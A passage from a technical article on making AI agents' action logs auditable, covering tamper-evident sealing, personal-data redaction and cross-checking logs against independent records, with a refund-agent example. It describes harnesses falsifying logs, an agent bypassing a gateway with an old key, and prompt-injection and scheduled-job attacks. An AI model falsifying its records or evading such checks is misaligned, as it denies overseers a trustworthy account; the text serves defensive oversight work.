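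The criticism is only partly right about tracing. According to Model Context Protocol's (2026) post on the release candidate, the July version standardizes the names of three fields that carry trace information with a request. The harness can put the same trace identifier into its calls to the ticket, refund and email servers, and each server can pass it on to the systems behind it. If they all record it, an investigator can match entries by identifier instead of by time, even when two refunds go out in the same minute.

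The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require anyone to do this. Its proposal on trace information specifies the format of the fields when software sends them, and mostly documents what some developers already did. It doesn't specify what a server should record besides the identifier. The result, according to the security firm Bishop Fox, is that most MCP servers log either nothing or little more than a tool name and a time.

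In March, the project's maintainers listed audit trails among the problems that companies were running into, and expected to solve most such problems through optional extensions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By August, most of the work for companies had gone into authorisation, according to the roadmap that replaced the March one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Its five priorities include agent identity but not audit trails. The maintainers announced in November that they plan to release the next version of the specification on 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so an operator that needs an audit log before then has to choose its own format.

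### Personal data, secrets and storage

A complete log of the refund run would contain the customer's complaint, address and payment account. Logs of other runs might include medical details from a ticket or a password someone pasted into a message. Storing all this together also gives an attacker a single target.

Logging full prompts takes a lot of space because each prompt repeats the whole conversation so far. If each step adds the same amount of text, a 200-step run logs about 100 times as much text as the conversation contains. The harness can avoid this by logging only what each step adds, along with any summary that replaces older messages. Processing time is a smaller concern. Nian and colleagues report that their tool Aegis delayed each call by a median of 8.3 milliseconds while checking it and producing log entries, whereas a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

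An operator can reduce what the log exposes in several ways, and each makes some questions unanswerable:

| Treatment | What an auditor can still check | What becomes uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the value | That the action took place | Every rule that uses the value |
| Replace each value with a consistent code | Whether two values match | What the value was, and whether an amount exceeds a limit |
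| Store one hash of the whole request | Whether a copy from elsewhere is genuine | Any single value in the request |
| Store the content separately and log a reference to it | Everything, while the content exists | The content, once someone deletes it |
| Keep only the beginning of long texts | What the beginning contained | Anything later in the text, including hidden instructions |

For the address rule, the log can replace the customer's address with a code. If entries 2 and 6 use the same code, a program can still confirm that the email went to the address on the record. For the approval rule, the log must keep the amount in plain form because the program has to compare it with 200 euros. The amount reveals little without a name.

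The codes should depend on a secret key. An ordinary hash of a refund amount offers almost no protection, because a computer can quickly try all 100,000 possible amounts up to 1,000 euros. A single hash of a whole request is harder to guess, but it can't show that the approval and the payment both name payee P, because their other details differ and so their hashes do too.

For free text such as an email, it is usually best for the log to hold only an identifier and a hash, with the text stored separately where few people can open it. Passwords and access tokens should not be kept in either place, because an auditor doesn't need their contents.

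The shop can then keep the two data stores for different periods. It might delete the texts of tickets and emails after 90 days and keep the amounts, codes, approvals and outcomes for years. It could still use the log to check refunds against all three rules. But if a customer complained on day 100 that an email had disclosed someone else's details, the shop would know only when the message went out and to whom. If the customer still had the email, the shop could use the saved hash to confirm that the text was genuine.

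Whoever deletes an entry should leave a marker in its place, so that nobody later mistakes the deletion for a logging failure. Sharif's draft includes these markers and calls them tombstones. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible, but they do not establish which privacy protections leave a log good enough for an audit. The shop can test this for its own rules by running its checks on a copy of the log with those protections applied and counting how many verdicts change to "undecidable".

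## Protecting the log from later alteration

Entry 5 of the refund log records a payment of 340 euros. If the log is an ordinary database table, an administrator can change that figure to 190, and the payment will look as if it never needed approval. An intruder who has taken over the harness could do the same, and the shop could do it before handing the log to a customer in a dispute.

A seal is a hash chain or signature that reveals later changes to a log but cannot prevent them. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey describe a design from the 1990s that a lot of later work builds on. They point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting log entries. Preventing deletion takes storage that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

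### Append-only storage

An append-only store accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones. If L(n) is the log after n entries, the store allows only this step:

```
L(n+1) = L(n) followed by e(n+1)
```

A common way to protect a log is to keep it in cloud storage with a lock that blocks changes to a file for a set period. This protection depends on whoever runs the store. An administrator who can remove the lock can change the log, and a customer who later receives a copy cannot tell whether it was changed.

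Schneier and Kelsey note that if the logging machine has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, it can simply send each entry there immediately. Cryptography helps when no such connection exists, or when the reader does not trust the owner of the storage.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1), e(i) )
```

H is a hash function, usually SHA-256, and e(i) is the entry. Each hash also covers the previous hash, so the last one depends on every entry in the log. The first entry has no previous hash, so *halo-record*, an open-source recorder for agents, uses 64 zeros in its place.

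The program must hash the same bytes every time. `{"amount": 340, "payee": "P"}` and `{"payee": "P", "amount": 340.0}` mean the same thing but have different hashes. If a database returned the fields in a different order, an untouched log would appear altered. Software therefore converts each entry to a canonical form before hashing it, with a fixed field order and a fixed way of writing numbers and characters. Sharif's draft format and halo-record both use a published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme.

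A change to the log's format can cause the same false alarm. The documentation of *waxseal*, a small logging library, describes a production system that began to hash additional fields without marking which rows followed the new rule. Every older row then failed verification. Each entry should include the format version the harness used to write it.

### Changing one amount in the refund log

Here are the last three entries of the refund run as a chain. The four-character hashes are invented, and real ones have 64 characters.

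| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | M approves 340 euros to P | 19d3 | a41c |
| 5 | 340 euros paid to P | a41c | 7f02 |
| 6 | Email sent to A | 7f02 | c95e |

Suppose someone changes the amount in entry 5 to 190 euros, then tries to repair the chain:

| What the person has changed | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The amount | Entry 5 now hashes to 3b88, but its stored hash is 7f02 |
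| Also the hash of entry 5 | Entry 6 gives 7f02 as the previous hash, but entry 5 now has 3b88 |
| Also the previous hash in entry 6 | Entry 6 now hashes to e0d6, but its stored hash is c95e |
| Also the hash of entry 6 | None |

After the last repair, the altered chain is consistent. Recomputing the hashes requires no secret, and a computer can do it in seconds even for a long log. Only someone who kept a copy of the original hash, c95e, can show that the log has changed.

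Removing entries from the end of a chain is even easier, because entries 4 and 5 still verify without entry 6. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a signed, chained agent log in which the checks caught changed entries and forged signatures but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Sharif's draft addresses this with a closing record that contains the number of entries. But if someone removes the closing record too, the log looks like it came from a run that crashed.

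### Signatures

A signature requires a private key to create and a public key to check:

```
s(i) = Sign( private key, h(i) )
Verify( public key, h(i), s(i) ) = valid or invalid
```

An administrator without the private key can still recompute every hash after entry 5, but cannot produce the matching signatures. Anyone who steals the key can produce them. If the harness keeps the key on its own machine, an intruder who takes over that machine will probably find it and can re-sign the whole log, including entries from months earlier. Signatures also don't prevent the shop from altering the log, because the shop owns the key.

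### Keys that the harness replaces and erases

Schneier and Kelsey limit the damage from a stolen key by using a new key for every entry. They use a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that only someone with the key can compute or check. In simplified form:

```
Z(j) = MAC( A(j), h(j) )
A(j+1) = H( A(j) ), then erase A(j)
```

Here Z(j) is the code stored with entry j, and A(j) is the key for that entry. A trusted machine keeps the first key, A(0), and can derive all the others from it. An intruder who breaks in after entry 5 finds only A(6). The intruder can hash A(6) to get the later keys but cannot reverse the hash to get A(5), and so cannot create a valid code for an altered entry 5.

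The checker has to test the authentication code on every entry. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, show that an intruder can alter earlier entries, rebuild the hash chain and use the current key to create a valid code for the newest entry. A checker who tests only that code will accept the altered log. The checker must also derive the keys in sequence from the initial key, A(0). Anyone with A(0) can forge the entire log, so the checker must be trustworthy.

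Another weakness, identified by Ma and Tsudik, is that an intruder can delete the newest entries, which are the most likely to show the break-in, and the trusted machine may have no record of how many there should be. Their remedy combines all signatures into one running total and erases the individual ones, so the intruder cannot take a deleted entry's signature back out of the total. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine closes the log by writing a final entry and erasing the last key, after which nobody can shorten the log unnoticed.

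None of this protects entries written after the break-in. From then on, the intruder has the current key and decides what the machine records.

### Merkle trees

A customer may want proof that one entry is in the log, and the shop may not want to reveal everyone else's entries. A Merkle tree makes this possible by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains:

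```
leaf(i) = H( e(i) )
parent  = H( left child, right child )
```

The last hash is the root. For entries 3 to 6 it is:

```
root = H( H(leaf(3), leaf(4)), H(leaf(5), leaf(6)) )
```

To prove that entry 5 is included, the shop gives the customer the entry, leaf(6) and the combined hash of leaves 3 and 4. The customer hashes entry 5, combines it with leaf(6), combines the result with the hash of leaves 3 and 4, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

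This proof contains two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

Merkle trees can also show that entries have only been added to a log, not changed or removed. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) describes public logs of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves, and uses Merkle trees to prove that a newer version of a log contains everything in an older one. But all these proofs are checked against a root. If the shop rewrites entry 5 and builds a new tree, it can produce valid proofs for the new root, so the customer needs to already have the old root to detect the change.

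### Copies that the operator does not control

Every method described so far fails against someone who controls both the log and its keys. The shop can close this gap by regularly giving an outsider a small piece of evidence.

| What leaves the shop | What it adds | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The latest hash, for a timestamp authority to sign with the current time | Proof that this version existed by then | Stop the shop from having two versions stamped and showing only one |
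| The latest hash, published where anyone can read it | Everyone can compare the log with the same hash | Restore a deleted entry |
| The latest hash and the number of entries, held by an outside witness | Evidence if someone removes the last entries | Help a customer who does not trust the witness |
| A full copy of the customer's own entries, held by the customer | The entries survive if the shop deletes them | Prove the copy genuine, unless the shop signed it |

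These measures protect only what the log contained at the last handover. If the shop sends its latest hash hourly, on the hour, an intruder at 11:40 can still rewrite the record of the payment from 11:01.

Several groups are writing formats for such records. *The Agent Record* (2026) proposes logs that outside witnesses countersign. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) lists several competing drafts and acknowledges that chaining and signing records are not new. The shop's choice of format probably matters less than finding an outsider its customers trust.

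### The integrity scale and the cost of sealing

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels:

| Level | Protection | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Someone can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links that follow |
| 3 | Signed | Outsiders can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system |

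A higher level is not always safer. A chain in an editable file counts as level 2, yet its last entries are easier to remove than those in a level 1 store. A log that the shop signs with its own key reaches level 3, but the shop can still rewrite and re-sign it. The scale has no level for outside copies, so an operator should also state who holds the key and who else holds the latest hash. Nian and colleagues add that signing an old log protects it only from later changes, because someone may already have altered it.

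In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) place their own tool, Aegis, at level 3. They sent 1,000 consecutive tool calls through a local installation and measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. This covers extracting text from the call, sending it to the checking service, scanning it for risks and applying the policies. The delay stayed within 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. A chart in the paper gives slightly different figures, with a median of 8.1 milliseconds. The local test leaves out delays on a company's network, and a call that Aegis holds for human review can wait up to five minutes.

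Yuan and colleagues do not give a separate figure for sealing, but other measurements suggest that it adds little to the delay. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), creating a signature of the type Aegis uses took 0.023 milliseconds and checking one took 0.067. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded a hash-chained event in 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for an unprotected one. Although that is 93 times as long, it is negligible compared with the time a model call takes, so speed is a poor reason to leave a log unsealed.

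### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of these methods in one system. For each event, the recorder stores the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It also stores where the agent's information, code and authority came from. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because the form of that reasoning varies between providers.

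The recorder chains the events and builds a Merkle tree for each batch, typically of 100. It then links the batch's root, M(t), to the previous batch:

```
R(t) = H( M(t), R(t-1) )
```

Finally, it writes R(t) to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The content of the events stays with the operator.

The researchers tested the system on artificial workloads of up to 10,000 events, on a single computer. They also tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, including the last two. Each row below adds a layer to the one above:

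| Configuration | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Structured events and hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| Blockchain anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. It also did not detect a fork, in which the operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. Only the outside anchor revealed the difference between the versions.

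The 100% result for Merkle trees holds only if the tree's own hashes remain unaltered. An intruder who can rewrite the log could probably also replace hashes stored on the same machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a shortened log after a break-in requires copies stored elsewhere. They describe the system as adding about 48 microseconds per event, though the plain log already took 20. On 38 events from real coding agents, it added about 14 microseconds.

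Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. These estimates combine computation measured on a test network with assumed fees. At one event per second, a batch takes 100 seconds to fill, and its events are unprotected until it is anchored. Smaller batches shorten that period but raise the cost proportionally.

### halo-record

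Companies can already install a simpler system, Brian Kuan's halo-record, a Python package that writes an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals to a hash-chained file. Anyone can verify the file without a key. In a test suggested in the documentation, the user deletes a line from the demonstration log and reloads the report, which then shows the damage.

halo-record logs a hash and a redacted summary of each argument, never the raw argument itself. The shop would have to check that refund amounts still appear in the redacted summaries before relying on halo-record for the approval rule.

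According to the documentation, an operator can delete a bad day's records and reseal the chain. To expose this, an outside witness periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. Zorz (2026) reports in *Halo-record* that Kuan plans to fund the project by running such a witness as a service. Kuan told Zorz that most users so far were engineers and security researchers trying it out.

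A witness can detect that someone removed a record it had already counted, but not that the recorder never wrote a record in the first place. The documentation therefore overstates the witness's role when it describes it as the way to prove completeness.

### Whether a blockchain adds anything

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain lets the parties to a dispute verify a log without agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. They base this on a comparison of trust assumptions and did not test their system against timestamps or other alternatives.

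A blockchain has one advantage over a timestamp alone, which is that it can expose conflicting versions of a log. A timestamp authority will sign two versions of the same log, and the shop can later produce whichever one suits it. In Agent Flight Recorder, the first root recorded on the blockchain for each batch counts, and a conflicting one is public evidence of misconduct. This works only if the parties establish in advance which blockchain account belongs to the shop. The shop must also still produce the log entries, because the blockchain holds only hashes.

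An outside witness that keeps the first hash it receives each hour would expose a second version of the log as well as a blockchain would. For a shop whose disputes involve customers, a bank or an auditor, a timestamp and a witness therefore offer nearly the same protection with a simpler system. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A blockchain is easier to justify when two companies' agents deal with each other and neither company accepts the other's choice of witness.

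### Deleting personal data from a chained log

If the chain's hashes cover a customer's complaint directly, deleting the complaint breaks the chain. Keeping the text in a separate store, with only its hash in the log, also avoids this problem:

```
digest = H( salt, text )
h(i)   = H( h(i-1), other fields, digest )
```

The salt is a random value that the shop stores with the text and deletes with it, so that nobody can later use the hash to confirm a guess at the text. The hash remains after the deletion, and every link can still be verified.

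*aiAuthZ* applies this idea to encrypted data. Its software clears the encrypted content of old rows but keeps the rows, and records the deletion in a new chain entry.

Destroying an encryption key can make backup copies unreadable too, but only if nobody can recreate the key. Agent Flight Recorder derives the key for each event from a batch key, so the operator must destroy the batch key as well. That would also make the other events in the batch unreadable, unless the operator first re-encrypted them. The batch key comes from a master secret, so someone with that secret could presumably regenerate it. A separate random key for each customer would avoid both problems. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying keys satisfies European data protection law depends on the circumstances.

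Sharif's draft instead replaces a deleted record with a tombstone. The next record's link no longer matches, so the tombstone stores the original hash and the checker accepts the break. This method is weaker, because someone who wants to hide a refund could replace its record with a tombstone and invent a reason for the deletion. If the shop uses tombstones, it should also add a chained entry for each deletion, as aiAuthZ does, and treat any tombstone without one as suspicious.

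### What a seal cannot show

A seal shows that a log has not changed since the harness wrote it. If the harness recorded a 340-euro payment as 190 euros, the chain would preserve the wrong amount. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false entries, the harness's seal still verified.

A seal does not show that the log was complete either. If the harness never recorded the payment, the email entry would link directly to the approval entry, and every hash would still be valid.

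*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) addresses part of this problem with software that blocks each action until its record is in durable storage. At the shop, the refund service would pay only after the log store confirmed it had stored the request. Refunds would stop whenever the log store was down. If an agent found an old key for account 42 and paid through a route without this check, the log would still have no entry, and the shop could discover the payment only from its bank or the refund service's books.

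## Comparing the log with an independent record

The refund service's books are an independent record of the same run because the harness does not control the service. Dai and colleagues call a log without an independent record to support it "hearsay", after the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct.

### Four places to make an independent record

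| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text sent to the model and the model's replies, including any refund it requested | Whether the refund service paid, and anything the harness did without the model |
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | Each request that passes through, with its amount and payee, and the response | Requests that take another route |
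| Operating system of the agent's machine | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | What the refund service did on its own machine |
| Target application, such as the refund service | The payment or refusal itself | What the agent read beforehand, and what it did in other systems |

For the shop, the target applications are the easiest place to start. The refund service and the mail server already keep records of what happened to the money and the messages.

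The provider is best placed to record what the model received, but it may not keep a copy. OpenAI offers a "Zero Data Retention" setting that excludes customer content from its abuse-monitoring logs. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

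A copy is also useful only if the customer can get it. Anthropic lets Claude Enterprise customers retrieve prompts, responses and tool-call content from some products, including Claude Code. Its activity feed records events such as logins and administrative changes and keeps them for six years, according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*. An operator should check before deployment which of these its contract includes.

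### Logs with only one writer

Dai and colleagues audited sixteen frameworks, most of them for coding agents, and found that none kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen had no append-only log.

A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company also found no such log. Human reviewers checked other parts of the audit but not this finding. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

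The 28 false logs that still passed their own hash-chain check came from aider, a coding harness that the researchers had modified. In 14 runs, the harness left a reply from the model out of the log. In the other 14, it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model never made.

### What readers could tell from the log alone

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a false log by reading it carefully. They had five harnesses carry out fourteen programming tasks, twice each. Eight tasks recreated faults from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. The study included 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

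Models from three companies then read the logs, along with two items from outside the harness: the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end. Each model had to identify the fault the agent had worked on, quote its evidence, and label which quotations were based on something other than the agent's own words. A fixed rule then checked those labels.

For a separate question, the researchers copied 115 logs and removed, changed or invented one entry in each copy. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. The readers saw only one version at a time. The table gives the results for the first set of runs:

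| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence corroborated, by own account | Evidence corroborated, by the rule | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

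The models were good at finding the fault, though they named it in at most 17% of runs when given only the final code. They also overstated the corroboration for their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. The rule for corroboration was itself lenient, because it accepted tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16 to 22% of the quotations came from outside the harness.

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean logs. Claude raised the fewest false alarms but missed half of the alterations. Its false alarms would still be a problem in practice. If someone had altered 100 of the shop's 10,000 logs, Claude would flag 49 of the altered logs and about 515 clean ones at these rates, so only about one in twelve flagged logs would have been altered.

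Omissions were especially hard to notice. The researchers showed Claude the logs from the modified aider and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Claude rejected all 14 logs with the invented statement, but only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. It also rejected 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

In the first set of runs, giving the models an independent record to read alongside the log barely changed how often they named the fault. The researchers used a program to check the log against that record for alterations, and did not ask the models to do so.

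### The two-way comparison

Their independent record, which they call a ledger, came from two points that a harness cannot bypass. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply. The agent's sandbox logged every program that started and every file that changed. The ledger was hash-chained, and an outside service timestamped its latest entry.

The program splits the log and the ledger into small units, such as one reply or one tool result, and looks for matches in both directions. If L is the agent's log and R is the independent record:

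```
omitted  = entries in R that have no match in L
invented = entries in L that have no match in R
```

A changed entry can appear in both lists. If the refund service's books show a payment of 340 euros and the log shows 190, the payment of 340 is missing from the log and the payment of 190 has no matching record outside the log.

Some mismatches have harmless causes. For example, a harness may add its own error messages to the log without sending them to the model. Each log format therefore needs a short list of exemptions. Dai and colleagues defined theirs by an entry's position and type rather than its wording, since an attacker could copy exempt wording.

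| Test | False or altered logs reported | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Modified aider | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| First set of runs, used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | not measured |
| Held-out logs from the DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

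The single false alarm on the held-out logs makes the program look more accurate than it is, because the researchers added some exemptions after reading those logs. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. The GPT-5.5 runs are stronger evidence, since the researchers set every rule before the first run. To check that the rules were not too lax to flag anything, they also compared 199 clean logs with the ledger of a different task, and the program flagged every log.

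### Missing tool calls in SWE-agent's logs

The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it does not accept.

In the GPT-5.5 runs, SWE-agent's logs omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 of the 28 logs were missing at least one call. The logs contained no false entries and no sign that anything was missing. At the shop, a harness with this flaw might log the approved refund but not an earlier request that it had rejected.

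Such gaps were uncommon. Of the 365 unaltered logs in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

### Attempts to defeat the comparison

Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the matching rules and the ledger, then asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 logs and avoid detection. The program caught all 65 entries with new text. It missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because it checked only whether that sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger.

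After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a stricter rule under which each ledger entry could generally support only one log entry. The rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness. The shop needs a similar rule for payments. If the agent's log lists two payments of 340 euros but the refund service made only one, the second log entry is unsupported, even though it matches the payment that was made.

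A harness can also give the model false information. In another test, modified software replaced a failed test result with a pass before the model or the log received it. The proxy recorded the false result because that was what the harness had sent. The sandbox had separately recorded the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. Comparing this code with the log exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

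### Limits and failed predictions

The study covered only programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and a single operator ran them all. The comparison also cannot fully check the last tool result of a run. A harness never sends that result back to the model, so the proxy cannot record it, and the sandbox records only whether the program behind it succeeded. The check for invented entries excludes the prompts that a harness writes, because no other component can confirm them.

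The researchers registered 59 predictions for their later experiments, of which 45 held as written and 11 failed. They expected the fault to remain unfixed in at least half of the runs with false test results, but it did so in only 2 of 14. They also expected Claude to have trouble recognising the invented statements in aider's logs, but it rejected all of them.

Other failures concerned the comparison itself. On one of the two harnesses added later, it found 8 of 10 invented entries, short of the researchers' prediction of at least 85%. On the other, their scoring script found only 3 of 8 omissions because it could not read the exported log properly. The program found all 8 once the researchers decoded the export, and the table above uses that count.

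None of the tasks involved payments or emails, so the detection rates do not apply to a refund agent. Matching may be easier for a refund agent, because a payment has a number and an amount, whereas the program had to match long passages of text.

### The refund run against two other records

Suppose the shop compares the log of the refund run with the refund service's books and the mail server's log. The first, second and fourth rows below come from the original run. The other two show discrepancies made up for this example.

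| Agent's log | Refund service's books | Mail server's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 euros to P refused | 340 euros to P refused | | Match |
| 340 euros to P paid, payment 903 | 340 euros to P paid, payment 903 | | Match |
| No entry | 150 euros to Q paid, payment 904 | | Missing from the agent's log |
| Email to A about the refund | | Message to A accepted | Match |
| Email to A with a returns label | | No entry | No support outside the agent's log |

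The harness may have omitted payment 904 from the log. But if the refund service identifies its caller only as account 42, the nightly batch job could have made the payment instead. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical case, in which a signed agent log contains three emails but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. A person may have sent the fourth, so the verdict is undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

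The email with the returns label may be an invention, or the harness may have logged it as sent just before the connection failed. The mail server may also have lost part of its log. Before calling an entry invented, the shop should check that the other record is complete for that period.

These two systems cannot confirm that the agent read the ticket, opened the customer record or obtained approval. The customer record matters most, because the address rule applies only after the agent has opened it. If the harness left that step out of the agent's log, an email to a stranger would appear to comply with the rule, and the mail server's log would still match the agent's. The shop therefore also needs the customer database's own access log and the approval system's record of the manager's decision.

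### One violation is easier to prove than a clean month

The shop might want to show that a manager approved every refund above 200 euros in March. A single such refund with no recorded approval disproves this, provided the approval system's records for the period are complete. If that system lost an hour of records, a missing approval does not prove that the refund was unapproved. Zhao recommends reporting the lost records as a separate failing.

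The agent's log alone can't prove the claim, because proof requires evidence about every payment. Zhao shows this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent pays two refunds, both with approval. In the second, it also pays a third without approval, and the harness leaves that payment out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any check that reads only the log must give the same verdict for both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

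The proof assumes that a harness may omit actions from the log but never logs actions that didn't happen. The modified aider did log such actions, so if the log shows an unapproved payment, the shop should confirm it in the refund service's books before treating it as a violation.

### AgentSight and other operating-system recorders

A coding agent can change files or start programs without contacting any application that keeps its own log, so the operating system is the natural place for a second record. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source recorder that uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system). The recorder requires no changes to the agent.

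AgentSight collects the text exchanged with the model as well as system events, such as programs starting and files opening. To link an event to a model reply, it uses three clues:

- whether the agent or one of its subprograms caused the event
- whether the event followed the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
- whether a filename, web address or command from the reply appears in the event

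A second language model then reviews the combined record. In one test, instructions hidden on a web page led a coding agent to send an outside server a system file that lists user accounts. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence and reduced 521 events to 37. The reviewing model identified an attack. This single demonstration does not establish a detection rate.

A short time window misses delayed actions. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who persuades an agent to schedule an hourly job. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the job and opens a connection to the attacker. The scheduler is not one of the agent's subprograms, so AgentSight would not link it to the agent. Bao and colleagues infer this from AgentSight's design and leave a direct comparison to future work.

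Their own recorder, AgentLoupe, attaches a label to every file the agent writes and passes that label to any program that later opens the file. It traced the scheduled job back to the original conversation. The researchers have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to spread when they should.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, also follow files from one program to the next, but without reading the model's traffic. In a controlled test, their recorder reconstructed a chain of events missing from the application's own trace. They assume that the kernel and the privileged program that starts the recorder are trustworthy. An agent that gained control of the kernel could presumably falsify this record too.

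### Matching records from different machines

If the mail server's clock were a minute slow, the server would date the confirmation email 11:01:07, before the payment at 11:01:58. The shop should therefore match entries by payment number, message identifier or run identifier, and use the time only to narrow the search. Such identifiers can also establish order. The record of payment 903 includes approval number 77, so the approval must have come first.

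The comparison should also run only after slow transactions have finished. Otherwise, a payment that the agent requested just before midnight may appear missing from that day's books.

Encryption limits what a recorder on the network can read. It can record that the harness contacted the refund service, but not how much money the harness requested. A gateway receives the request, reads it and passes it on, so it can record the amount. AgentSight reads the text on the agent's machine, just before encryption or just after decryption. Its documentation, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, says this works with Claude Code and Gemini CLI but not with the code editor Cursor. Even a gateway cannot read content that the provider has encrypted for its own use, such as the model reasoning that Codex passes back to OpenAI.

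### When the same company owns both records

The shop owns the harness, the refund service and the mail server. Separate teams may run them, which protects against a faulty or compromised harness. But an administrator with access to all three could alter all the records so that they still match, and a customer in a dispute with the shop has little reason to trust matching records.

Outsiders hold copies of some records. The shop's bank has a record of the payment, the customer has the email, and the model provider may have the conversation. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each was identical to the ledger's copy. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned only 426 of 584 copies, though all of those matched.

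Two records kept by different owners can also have the same source. If the harness tells the refund service that it is acting for Ana, and the service copies her name into its own record, a match shows only that the harness gave the same name twice. The service's record of the amount it paid is independent, but its record of Ana's name is independent only if the service checked a signed token. The shop should therefore note who supplied each field as well as who stored it.

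### Actions that pass no observed point

If the agent bypassed the gateway with an old key, the refund service's records would still show the payment. But if it pasted a customer's details into a web form, neither the refund service nor the mail server would have a record of it.

Dai and colleagues prevented such detours by letting the harness connect to the network only through the logging proxy. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the harness made no successful connection by any other route. The shop could similarly block the agent's machine from reaching anything but the gateway and make the refund service accept requests only from the gateway. Each new tool would then need a recorded route before the agent could use it.

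### Costs

An independent record adds little delay. The proxy in the Hearsay study added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds to each model call. The operating-system recorders slowed whole tasks by a few per cent:

| Recorder | Who measured it | Increase in task time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | 0.4–4.9% |
| AgentSight | Bao and colleagues | 1.7–4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | Bao and colleagues | 4.5–8.0% |
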